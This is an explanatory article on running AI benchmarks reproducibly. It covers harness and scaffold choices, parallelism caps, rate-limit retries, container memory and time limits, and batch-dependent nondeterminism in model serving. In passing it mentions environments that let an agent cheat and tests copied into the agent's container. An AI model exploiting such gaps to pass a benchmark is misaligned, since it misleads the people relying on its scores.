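# Reproducible benchmark runs for frontier AI models: parallel running, limits and logs

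## What a harness does and what it means to reproduce a score

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark on an AI model. It sends the benchmark's tasks to the model, stops the model when it reaches a limit, scores the model's work and writes a log of the run. A benchmark consists only of tasks and a rule for marking them, so whoever runs it has to decide how long the model may work, which tools it has and how fast the machine is. Each of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same.

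Early benchmarks for language models involved fewer such choices because most asked a question and graded a single reply. Developers now also test models as agents, which work through a task over many steps using a command line, a browser or other tools. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

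### One task from start to score

Inspect is a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The tutorial in the Inspect documentation sets up a capture-the-flag benchmark, in which the model gets a Linux machine and has to find a string of text (the flag) hidden on it.

The harness first loads the dataset. Each item, which Inspect calls a sample, holds the text of the challenge, the correct flag and any files that belong on the machine. For each sample, the harness then starts a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent can run commands. It copies the files in and runs a setup script if the sample has one. According to the institute's *Sandboxing* page, every sample gets its own sandbox even when the benchmark defines a single configuration for all of them, so an agent that breaks its machine in one sample does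 not affect the next. The tool code runs outside the sandbox, in the harness's own process, and passes only the commands in, so a web-search tool can still reach the internet when the sandbox has no network connection.

The harness calls the model with the challenge and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a directory. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again with the longer conversation. Inspect's standard agent, which the institute's *ReAct Agent* page describes, repeats this loop until the model calls a tool named "submit". If the model replies without a tool call, the agent adds an instruction to continue or submit.

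Some attempts end before the model submits an answer. The tutorial caps the conversation at 30 messages, and other benchmarks cap tokens, time or cost. The institute's *Setting Limits* page explains that when an attempt reaches such a limit, the harness leaves the loop early and scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect, rather than recording an error. If the connection to the container fails, the harness does not pass the failure to the model, and the sample ends in an error state.

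The scorer in the tutorial checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer. In many agent benchmarks, the scorer checks the state of the machine instead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports it has booked a flight. The scorer has to check whether the reservation exists in the database. After scoring, the harness records the sample in the log and removes the sandbox. Once all samples are done, it averages their scores into the published figure.

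### Harness, scaffold and model

The scaffold is the part of the setup that turns a model into an agent. It consists of the loop, the prompts, the tools and the rules for managing a long conversation. The harness runs the scaffold, and the scaffold calls the model. Usage varies; Anthropic, for example, calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the surrounding software an "evaluation harness". Anthropic also notes that a test of "an agent" measures the scaffold and model together.

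In Inspect, the scaffold is a separate component called the "solver". The institute's *Tasks* page shows a capture-the-flag benchmark where one command-line option selects either a bare tool loop or the standard agent, while the dataset and scorer stay the same. Two teams could therefore report scores for the same model, benchmark and harness but have tested different agents.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found in its Gradient Updates newsletter that the choice of scaffold greatly affects scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models. To measure a model's best performance, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code, though this makes results somewhat less reproducible.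 It also found that scores depended on which company served the model, especially for open models that many companies host.

### The main harnesses in 2026

AISI develops Inspect with the company Meridian Labs and first released it in May 2024. It comes with more than 200 ready-made benchmarks and can also run outside agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, the oldest of the harnesses described here, which developed around question answering. Even for question answering, harnesses have different default settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that lm-evaluation-harness set the temperature to 0.0 for models behind an API, OpenAI's simple-evals used 0.5, and the script for OpenAI's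 gpt-oss models used 1.0. Each also used a different prompt.

Harbor comes from the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench originally had its own harness, which its *Harness* page still documents. Harbor's code repository dates from August 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists the faults that the new task format was meant to fix. For example, it had been easy for task authors to copy the tests into the agent's own container. A Harbor task has an instruction, an environment and a test script that writes a numerical reward to a file. According to the Harbor project, these tasks do not depend on its software, and Meridian Labs has documented the format for use in Inspect. A Terminal-Bench score alone therefore does not show which harness produced it.

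NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator has ready-made scorers for text, code and answers that need a second model as judge. According to NVIDIA's *Scoring* page, the software labels infrastructure faults separately from agent timeouts, and it still scores the unfinished work when an agent runs out of time.

### Samples, attempts, epochs and runs

A sample is one item of the benchmark, and an attempt is one complete try by the model at that item. An epoch is one pass over all the samples, so five epochs over 100 samples give 500 attempts. A run is one execution of the harness on a benchmark with fixed settings, and it may contain several epochs. Other tools and documents use different names for these things. The most confusing is "task", which means the dataset, solver and scorer together in Inspect but a single item in Harbor's *Core Concepts*.

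| Meaning | Inspect | Harbor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item (sample) | sample | task | task |
| One complete try (attempt) | one epoch of a sample | trial | trial |
| All the items | dataset | dataset | evaluation suite |
| One execution (run) | eval | job (may cover several models) | eval run |
| Scaffold | solver or agent | agent | agent harness |

When a run has several epochs, Inspect by default first averages the scores of each sample and then averages over samples, as the institute's *Scoring Metrics* page sets out (October 2026). With n samples, K epochs and cᵢ correct attempts at sample i:

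score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ / K)

If a model solves one sample in all four attempts and another in one of four, its score is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 62.5%.

In statistics and in much writing about AI, "sample" means one draw from the model, or one attempt at a task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports 6,390 samples from nine models, with ten for each pairing of task and model. If every model tried every task, there were 71 distinct tasks. Treating 6,390 as the size of the benchmark would greatly overstate its coverage, because repeated attempts at one task don't test any other task.

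Inspect's standard agent also has a setting called "attempts", which limits how many answers the model may submit within one attempt in the sense used here. With a value of 3, as in the capture-the-flag tutorial, the harness scores the model's first submission, and if it is wrong, the model continues in the same conversation and may submit up to twice more. The resulting score is the share of flags found within three submissions, where the model learns of each failure before submitting again. A team that left the setting at its default of 1 (October 2026) should expect a lower score from the same model.

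### Repeatable, reproducible and comparable

A score is repeatable if the same team, with the same setup, gets it again within the team's stated noise. It is reproducible if another team, working from the published record, gets it within that noise. Two scores are comparable if they differ only because of the thing being compared, usually the model.

A team can repeat a score without knowing every setting that produced it. Inspect accepts settings from the benchmark's own definition, code that adapts it, environment variables and the command line, with each source overriding the one before. The environment variables can sit in a small file that Inspect looks for in the current directory and then in the directories above it. If a team set the temperature in that file months ago, its own score stays steady from run to run. An outsider who copies the published benchmark and command gets a different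 temperature and perhaps a different score, and neither side can see why. Inspect can export the settings a run actually used from the log, which solves the problem if the team publishes them.

Scores can also be repeatable and still not comparable. Suppose two laboratories test their own models on the same agent benchmark. The first stops every attempt at 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and gets 51%, 52% and 51% in three runs. The second allows 50 million and gets 59%, 60% and 59%. Each result may well be reproducible, but the eight-point gap could come from the models or from the budgets. The budget alone can produce a gap of about that size. In results from March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Those were cybersecurity tasks, and the figure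 may differ in other fields.

Scores can also be comparable but noisy. Suppose one team runs GPQA Diamond once on each of two models, with the same prompt, temperature and scorer, and gets 76% and 79%. When Epoch AI ran a gpt-oss model on these questions with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing the implementation. A three-point difference on 198 questions is therefore weak evidence for ranking two models. Repeating the runs would reduce this noise, but it would not help the two laboratories with different token caps learn which model is better.

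### Why agent tasks are harder to reproduce

To reproduce a question-answering score, another team needs the questions, the prompt, the model settings and the rule for marking answers. To reproduce a score on agent tasks, the team needs much more. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excluded agent tasks from the scope of its best-practice document. It said many of its recommendations still applied, but that agents raised additional problems of reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration.

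The machine an agent runs on can affect its score. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a Harbor task has a settings file that specifies timeouts and the processors and memory the task needs. An example in Inspect's documentation gives the container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. An agent that tries to compile a large program there may run out of memory, while the same commands would succeed in a larger container. The software can change too. Inspect's default container image (October 2026) is identified by a label that its publisher can attach to a newer image at any time, so AISI explains how to fix the exact version by its digest, a fingerprint of the contents. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI still rates the effect of the environment as moderate compared with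 that of the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat.

Time limits can also affect a run. One of Inspect's examples limits each command to three minutes and the whole attempt to fifteen. Suppose the agent runs a test suite that takes 170 seconds on an idle machine but 190 on a busy one. On the busy machine, the harness stops the test suite before it finishes, and the model receives a timeout message instead of the test results, which may change everything it does afterwards.

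Small differences can also grow larger in a long conversation because, as Anthropic points out, an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound. If an agent needs 40 turns (a turn is one reply from the model) and each turn carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake from which it cannot recover, it gets through all 40 turns 67% of the time. At 2% per turn, it does so 45% of the time. A change that would lower the score by one point on single questions therefore lowers it by 22 points here. Real agents do recover from many mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller, but any slight change in the prompt or the machine affects every turn.

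A long conversation can also fill the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. As of October 2026, Inspect's standard agent stops at that point by default. If compaction is switched on, the agent instead shortens what the model sees of the earlier conversation and continues, so it may still solve the task.

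## Running samples in parallel on shared machines

A run of 500 attempts at 20 minutes each would take almost seven days if the harness ran them one at a time, but a little over four hours if it ran 40 at once. Harnesses therefore run many samples in parallel, and most users assume that this shortens the run without affecting the score.

### Separate caps for separate resources

An agent uses different resources at different times. While the model writes a reply, the agent uses a connection to the provider's API and the local machine is almost idle. When the reply contains a command, the agent needs processor time, memory and disk in its sandbox, and another sample can use the connection. Inspect has a separate cap for each resource. UK AISI's *Parallelism* gives the defaults (November 2026).

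| Setting | What it caps | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `max_samples` | samples in progress within one benchmark | follows the current connection limit |
| `max_connections` | requests in progress to one model | adaptive, up to 100 |
| `max_sandboxes` | sandboxes open at once | for Docker, twice the number of processors |
| `max_subprocesses` | commands running at once | the number of processors |

The lowest limit determines how much runs in parallel. On a machine with eight processors, the defaults allow 16 Docker sandboxes and eight commands at once. Even if the provider would accept 100 requests at a time, only 16 agents can work at once, and if nine of them issue a command in the same second, one command waits. On a machine with 64 processors, the defaults allow 128 sandboxes, so the connection limit is lower. Two teams that start a benchmark with the same command on different machines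 can therefore run at very different levels of concurrency, even if neither chose a limit.

For benchmarks with tools, UK AISI advises setting `max_samples` higher than the number of connections, because some samples will always be running commands instead of calling the model. It also warns that pushing container software to its limits can cause instability and failed evaluations. When a team tests several models side by side, each model has its own connection cap but they all share the sandbox cap, so one model's agents add load to the machine that another model's agents are using.

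### The adaptive controller

Providers refuse requests above a rate limit, and the highest number of connections that avoids refusals depends on the account, the length of the requests and the time of day. Since version 0.3.217, Inspect has had a controller that searches for this number during the run. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* sets out its rules, with these defaults in November 2026:

1. The controller starts with a limit of 20 requests in progress per model.
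2. It doubles the limit until the provider first refuses a request for exceeding the rate limit.
3. After a refusal, it cuts the limit to 0.8 of its value.
4. It makes no further cut for 15 seconds, so a burst of refusals counts once.
5. From then on, it raises the limit by 5% after each round without a refusal.
6. It never goes above 100 or below 10.

If the provider refuses nothing, the limit rises from 20 to 40, 80 and then 100, and stays there. If the provider can handle about 70 requests at a time, the limit reaches 80, drops to 64 after the first refusal, and climbs through 67 and 70 until the next one. It then keeps moving up and down for the rest of the run. If the provider suddenly accepts far fewer requests, the limit takes eleven cuts to fall from 100 to its minimum of 10. This takes at least 150 seconds, during which the provider keeps refusing requests.

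Server errors and broken connections stop the limit from growing but do not reduce it, because sending fewer requests would not end an outage at the provider. The limit has a minimum of 10 to keep costs down. Providers charge less for text they have processed recently, and Anthropic, for example, keeps such text for five minutes. If many samples share a few connections, more than five minutes can pass between two calls from the same sample, which makes each request more expensive. An attempt with a cost cap could then stop earlier even though the model behaved the same way.

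Setting `--max-connections 20` turns the controller off and fixes the cap at 20. A fixed cap is easier to report, but the user has to guess the right number, and too high a number causes refusals and long waits. With the controller on, two runs of the same command may differ in concurrency from minute to minute. An operator can also change the ceiling during a run. Inspect's log records every change to the limit with its time and reason, so a reader with the log can still see how the limit varied.

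Another framework, described in Braintrust's *Understanding concurrency in evaluation tasks and scorers* (2025), starts all items at once unless users set a cap with `max_concurrency`. This may work well for short questions, but it can cause failures when running agents. *HiveMind* (2026) tested agents on a simulated API that imposed rate limits and random errors. When ten or more agents ran without coordination, 72% to 100% of them failed, compared with 0% to 18% when a scheduler queued their requests. Inspect would probably have slowed down rather than failed, since by default it retries refused requests indefinitely. Some teams set a low limit. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks that ran on Harbor, allowed four tasks at once to protect Docker and avoid rate limits.

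### The argument that parallelism only changes speed

The usual assumption about parallel runs follows from four premises:

- Samples share no state, so what one agent does cannot affect another.
- The model's answers do not depend on how busy its servers are.
- Nothing that affects the score is measured by the clock.
- The harness handles errors neutrally, so extra failures under load push the score neither up nor down.

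If all four premises hold, every attempt has the same chance of success however many others are running, so concurrency cannot change the expected score. The premises may not hold for a particular benchmark. They nearly hold for multiple-choice questions when the scorer compares a single letter. Even then, a provider's servers may compute slightly different answers when they process more requests together, and a harness that counts failed requests as wrong answers will lower the score when more requests fail. Whether samples share state, and whether a clock affects the score, depends mostly on the harness and the machine.

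### Shared state and shared hardware

Separate sandboxes keep agents away from each other's files. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tested this isolation directly by comparing eight parallel workers with a single sequential worker, and the verdicts were the same in all 156 matched cases. The result applies to that benchmark's containers. Samples that write to the same outside service, such as a shared test account, could still interfere with each other.

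Sandboxes on the same machine also share its processors, memory and disk, and this sharing is much harder to remove. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much this slows agents. They first ran each benchmark one request at a time with Gemini 3 Flash and recorded the model's replies. They then replayed those replies on a virtual machine with 24 processors and ran the tool calls again, while new requests arrived at 0.5 to 6 per second. Because the replies were identical, any change in duration came from the local machine.

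From the lowest request rate to the highest, the average time per request rose 2.4-fold on SWE-bench and 6.4-fold on BigCodeBench, where the agent writes Python code that uses existing libraries. It did not noticeably change on APPS, a set of programming puzzles. SWE-bench used all the processor capacity at two requests per second. The bottleneck for BigCodeBench was the disk. Even at the lowest rate, it wrote about 200 megabytes per second, close to the disk's limit of 207, so an operator who monitored only the processors would have missed the cause of the slowdown.

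Choi and colleagues also tried capping simultaneous tool calls at the number of processors, the same rule Inspect uses by default for subprocesses. On a question-answering benchmark with heavy local search, this made requests 3.2 times faster on average. On SWE-bench it made them 2.8 times slower, because commands lost more time queueing than they saved by running on a less busy machine.

The model's speed also affects how crowded the machine gets. With two processors for SWE-bench, containers hit their processor limit in 78% of scheduling periods. When the researchers made the recorded replies take three times as long, this fell to 41%, because commands from different agents overlapped less. A fast model's agents may therefore run on a more crowded machine than a slow model's, even at the same concurrency.

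The experiment measured running time, not scores. An agent that runs 2.4 times slower will still solve the same tasks if it has unlimited time and its commands don't depend on timing. The slowdown affects the score when something in the setup has a deadline.

### Deadlines in agents, scorers and connections

Timeouts cause a large share of failures on many agent benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Claude Code, although the models tested differed between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2 at the standard time limit, but most of this gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. Busy machines do not cause all of these timeouts,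 since a slow agent can also run out of time on an idle machine. But when so many attempts end at the deadline, a moderate slowdown can turn some successes into failures.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, and its maintainers say that frontier models now rarely or never reach it. Version 4.0 also had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. However, eight hours of sandbox time is expensive when an agent gets stuck, and few teams can let every failed attempt run that long.

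Scorers can also have time limits. Inspect's `math` scorer extracts a formula from the model's answer, parses it and checks whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. Parsing has a time limit so that a strange expression cannot hold up the run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* notes that this limit uses clock time on the machine that runs the harness, which makes it sensitive to concurrent load. If parsing the model's answer takes too long, the scorer marks the answer incorrect, so a correct answer can be marked wrong because the machine was busy. If parsing the reference answer takes too long, that reference goes unscored.

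This is probably rare, since most answers are short. It matters mainly because mathematics questions look safe from such effects. They need no sandbox and only one reply from the model, so a team might reasonably run a hundred at a time.

The effect can be much bigger when grading involves a large test suite. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), the evaluator divided a program's tests into groups and allowed one hour per group. In one run, it cut off a group of 542 tests, and the run scored 62.6. When the researchers relaxed the limit and graded the same program again, it scored 83.4, so the time limit accounted for the entire 20.8-point difference. The tests were running one after another, so having the grader run them in parallel might have helped.

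Most providers' client libraries also give up if they can't establish a connection within five seconds. Inspect handles its samples in a shared loop, and heavy computation can hold up that loop for several seconds. The deadline may then pass even though the operating system has already made the connection. The cause in this example is an overloaded harness, not a fault in the provider or the sandbox. UK AISI therefore allows 60 seconds by default.

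### Retry waits and the working limit

An attempt also loses time when the provider refuses its requests. Inspect waits 3 seconds after the first refusal of a request and doubles the wait after each further refusal, up to a maximum of 30 minutes. Until that maximum applies, the total wait after k refusals is:

total wait = 3 × (2ᵏ − 1) seconds

For eight refusals in a row, the waits are 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 and 384 seconds, which total 765 seconds. If the attempt has a clock limit of 900 seconds, only 135 seconds remain for everything else, including the work done before the first refusal. A ninth refusal would start a 768-second wait, and the attempt would time out during it.

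Eight refusals in a row are unusual, but short waits also add up. If an agent needs 40 turns and the provider refuses each request twice before accepting it, the agent waits 9 seconds per turn and 360 seconds overall, which is 40% of its time. Running more samples at once makes refusals more likely because all the samples share the same rate limit.

Inspect's working limit is meant to solve this problem. The clock limit counts all elapsed time, while the working limit excludes time that the harness recognises as waiting. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this includes failed requests, the pauses before their retries, queues for a connection, sandbox or subprocess, and waits for a person to approve an action. One of the institute's examples gives each attempt a working limit of 600 seconds and a clock limit of 1,800 seconds. An agent that works for 500 seconds and waits for 765 finishes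 after 1,265 seconds, within both limits, but would have failed with only the 900-second clock limit. With nine refusals, it would need 2,033 seconds and fail by exceeding the 1,800-second clock limit.

Working time can undercount how long an agent computes. If an agent starts a long compilation in the background and the provider then refuses its next model call, the compilation continues while the harness counts the attempt as waiting. The same can happen with commands that an agent such as Claude Code runs on its own inside the sandbox, because Inspect cannot track them. An attempt with many refusals may therefore get more uncounted computing time than one with none. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a sample can run much longer than its working limit for this reason, and advises always setting a clock limit as well.

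Inspect can also overcount working time. Some providers' software retries refused requests internally. Inspect normally detects these retries and excludes them, but for a few providers, including Azure AI, SageMaker and Grok, it can't separate them from the successful request, so they count as working time. The same model with the same working limit may therefore have less usable time through one provider than through another.

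The working limit's biggest gap is that it excludes only time spent waiting. If a command takes three minutes on an idle machine and seven on a crowded one, all seven minutes count as work, and so does the time a busy provider takes to generate a reply. The slowdown that Choi and colleagues measured on SWE-bench came largely from commands competing for processors, so a working limit would not have compensated for it.

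### Anthropic's experiment with container resources

A crowded machine can run short of memory as well as time. The software that runs containers gives each one a guaranteed allocation of memory, which the machine reserves for it, and a separate kill threshold, the amount at which the software stops the container by force. If a benchmark gives a single figure, such as 4 gigabytes, a team may use it for both, and then even a brief spike above 4 gigabytes ends the attempt.

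Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic was using the benchmark's resource figures both as the amount guaranteed to each container and as the limit above which the container was killed. The leaderboard ran on a service that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

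Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the stated figures (1x) to no cap at all, and kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

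The 5.3-point fall in errors does not by itself explain the 6-point rise in the score. Up to 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points without a clear change in the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory let agents succeed with approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

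One task, fitting a type of statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how a tight memory limit can favour one AI model over another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory, so they can succeed under the same limit. Both approaches can work under a looser limit.

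Anthropic repeated the comparison on SWE-bench with 227 problems and ten attempts at each. With five times the baseline memory, the score was 1.54 points higher. The smaller effect makes sense because repairing a bug usually takes less memory than the heavier tasks in Terminal-Bench. The effect had the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested it on models from other companies.

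Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both a resource guarantee and a higher threshold for each task. To choose the gap between them, a team runs the benchmark at both levels and checks that the scores agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the guarantee passed this check and cut infrastructure errors by almost two thirds. Other benchmarks will need different multiples. Terminal-Bench used this method to set time, processors and memory for version 4.0, and it treats a change in these resources as a reason to rerun all attempts.

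For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues measured the resources that each task's reference solution and tests needed, then raised tight budgets to at least 1.5 times that amount. This ensures that each task is possible and takes less compute, because no model has to run. Unlike Anthropic's method, it does not show whether more memory would raise the agents' scores. They also found that container services such as Docker and Daytona enforce memory limits differently, so the same limit in a task file can have different effects.

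How much of the band a container can use also depends on how many containers run at once. For example, a machine might have 64 gigabytes of memory and run containers that each have a guarantee of 4 gigabytes and a kill threshold of 12. With four containers running, each can use its full 12 gigabytes. With 16 running, the guarantees take up all the memory, and a container can exceed 4 gigabytes only while another uses less than its share. The settings are the same, but the agents on the full machine are working much closer to the strict 1x condition. Anthropic's results suggest that this would not have changed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score much within a 3x band, but it could well have caused more errors.

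This is an inference, because the experiment varied resources but not concurrency. Anthropic lists the concurrency level among the things that could influence a score but does not measure its effect. It also says it observed, anecdotally, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the provider's API was slower at busy times. Its advice to run a benchmark at several times and on several days is still an easy precaution for an outside team without dedicated hardware. Until teams document and match their resource settings, Anthropic would be sceptical of leaderboard differences of less than 3 points.

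### The same code on four types of machine

Some benchmarks score agents on how fast their code runs. The agent receives a working program and has to make it faster. The scorer then compares the new running time with the original one and with that of a human expert's reference patch.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested whether the reference patches would still count as improvements on other machines. For all 740 tasks in three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, they ran the original program and the reference patch on four types of Google Cloud machine. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, but the processors were different generations of Intel and AMD chips. They ran three rounds on each machine type, so every task had twelve replays. They did not use an AI model, so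 the code was identical in every replay.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch faster in all 12 replays | Patch meets the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

The benchmarks set a minimum speed-up. GSO, for instance, generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every selected test, and SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%.

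SWE-Perf did worst mainly because most of its reference patches barely changed the running time, rather than because of noisy machines. The median change was 0.03%, so even a small disturbance can make a patch look slower than the original. Typical improvements in GSO and SWE-fficiency are more than half, so the same disturbance hardly matters there. SWE-Perf's running times also varied less between replays, with a median standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points, against 3.81 for GSO and 2.41 for SWE-fficiency.

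A patch with an independent 95% chance of meeting the rule in each replay would pass all twelve only 54% of the time, so the low counts exaggerate how often a single evaluation would go wrong. They still show that a speed-up measured on one machine may not appear on another. Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors accept only reference patches whose gains are clearly larger than the noise.

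Results on ordinary bug-fixing benchmarks depend less on the machine, because a test that passes on one processor usually passes on another. If a test has a time limit, though, its result can depend on how fast the machine runs, as with the grader that stopped after an hour.

### Evidence on concurrency alone

A team could test directly whether parallel running changes scores. It would run the same model on the same tasks and machine, once with few samples in progress and once with many. As of November 2026, no published experiment of this kind appears to include enough attempts to detect a difference of a few points.

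The closest test of concurrency is in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which ran a small coding agent on the same 24 tasks on two machines. On a hosted machine with four graphics processors, the agent solved four tasks in each of two runs. On a workstation that ran jobs in parallel, it solved between two and five tasks in each of seven runs, as the researchers changed the software that ran the agent. It succeeded in 16.7% of attempts on the hosted machine and 14.9% on the workstation, a gap that chance could easily produce. The agent solved only six different tasks across all the runs, so each total depended on how many of those six it happened to solve. Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about concurrency, because the workstation also had a single graphics processor and ran most of the jobs in containers.

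A convincing test would need far more attempts, roughly 4,400 independent ones at each level of concurrency, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference around a score of 50%. Using the same tasks at both levels would reduce that number, but the test would still be expensive for agents that run for hours. This may be why researchers have measured the effects on speed, memory and isolation separately.

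Without such a test, the safest course is to keep the machine well below its limits and publish how many agents shared it. For example, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) used two servers, each with 32 virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. On benchmarks without an additional clock limit, up to 16 agents ran on a server at once. On Terminal-Bench, which has such a limit, the maximum was four, and nothing else from the experiments ran on that server. The paper also states which speed tier was bought from the model's provider, because a faster tier gives an agent more turns before the deadline, and acknowledges that the effect on scores was not measured.

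## Why the same model answers the same prompt differently

On most servers, a model's answers depend on how busy the servers are, even when a team chooses settings that should remove all randomness. Running a benchmark in parallel can therefore change the answers as well as the speed.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these logits into probabilities. The serving software then picks a token. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable one. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a fixed seed keeps the random numbers the same in every run. Even at temperature 0 or with a fixed seed, the text is certain to be the same only if the probabilities are the same, and they usually differ slightly from run to run.

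### From the order of a sum to a different text

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the format has no room for the remaining 3.4. How much a sum loses this way depends on which numbers the computer adds first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

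(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to the huge number and loses it in rounding. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. When the company's researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

Each logit depends on many sums with thousands of terms. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits, so rounding affects almost every step.

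The order of these sums depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, a kernel (a program that does the arithmetic on a graphics processor, or GPU) can assign each sum to a single GPU core. With a small batch, this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how many other requests the server is handling. The harness's concurrency cap affects the batch size, as does other users' traffic when the model runs on a public API.

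These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reports one run that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and another that gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0, the first run chose "know" and the second chose "have", so the model then continued from different texts.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them while the server handled six requests per second. The two responses to a request were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

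### Thinking Machines Lab's experiment

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same prompt gets different answers because the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would return the same answers. The same problem therefore affects servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips. An older explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of small computations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of the sum changes every time if the GPU adds up the results as they arrive. Some GPU operations do work this way, but according to the lab, the ones a language model normally uses to generate text do not. For example, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result down to the last bit.

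If batch size causes the variation, engineers can remove it by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. If the older explanation were right, the variation would be hard to avoid without giving up parallel computation. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which reduced speed by about 20% in the company's test. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier text, is harder because the kernel usually has to split long texts. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. It might divide 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

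The company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

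The deterministic kernels were slower. A smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the default kernels and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the default.

### Deterministic modes in current servers

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, have both added deterministic modes based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the SGLang version in the same month as the original experiment.

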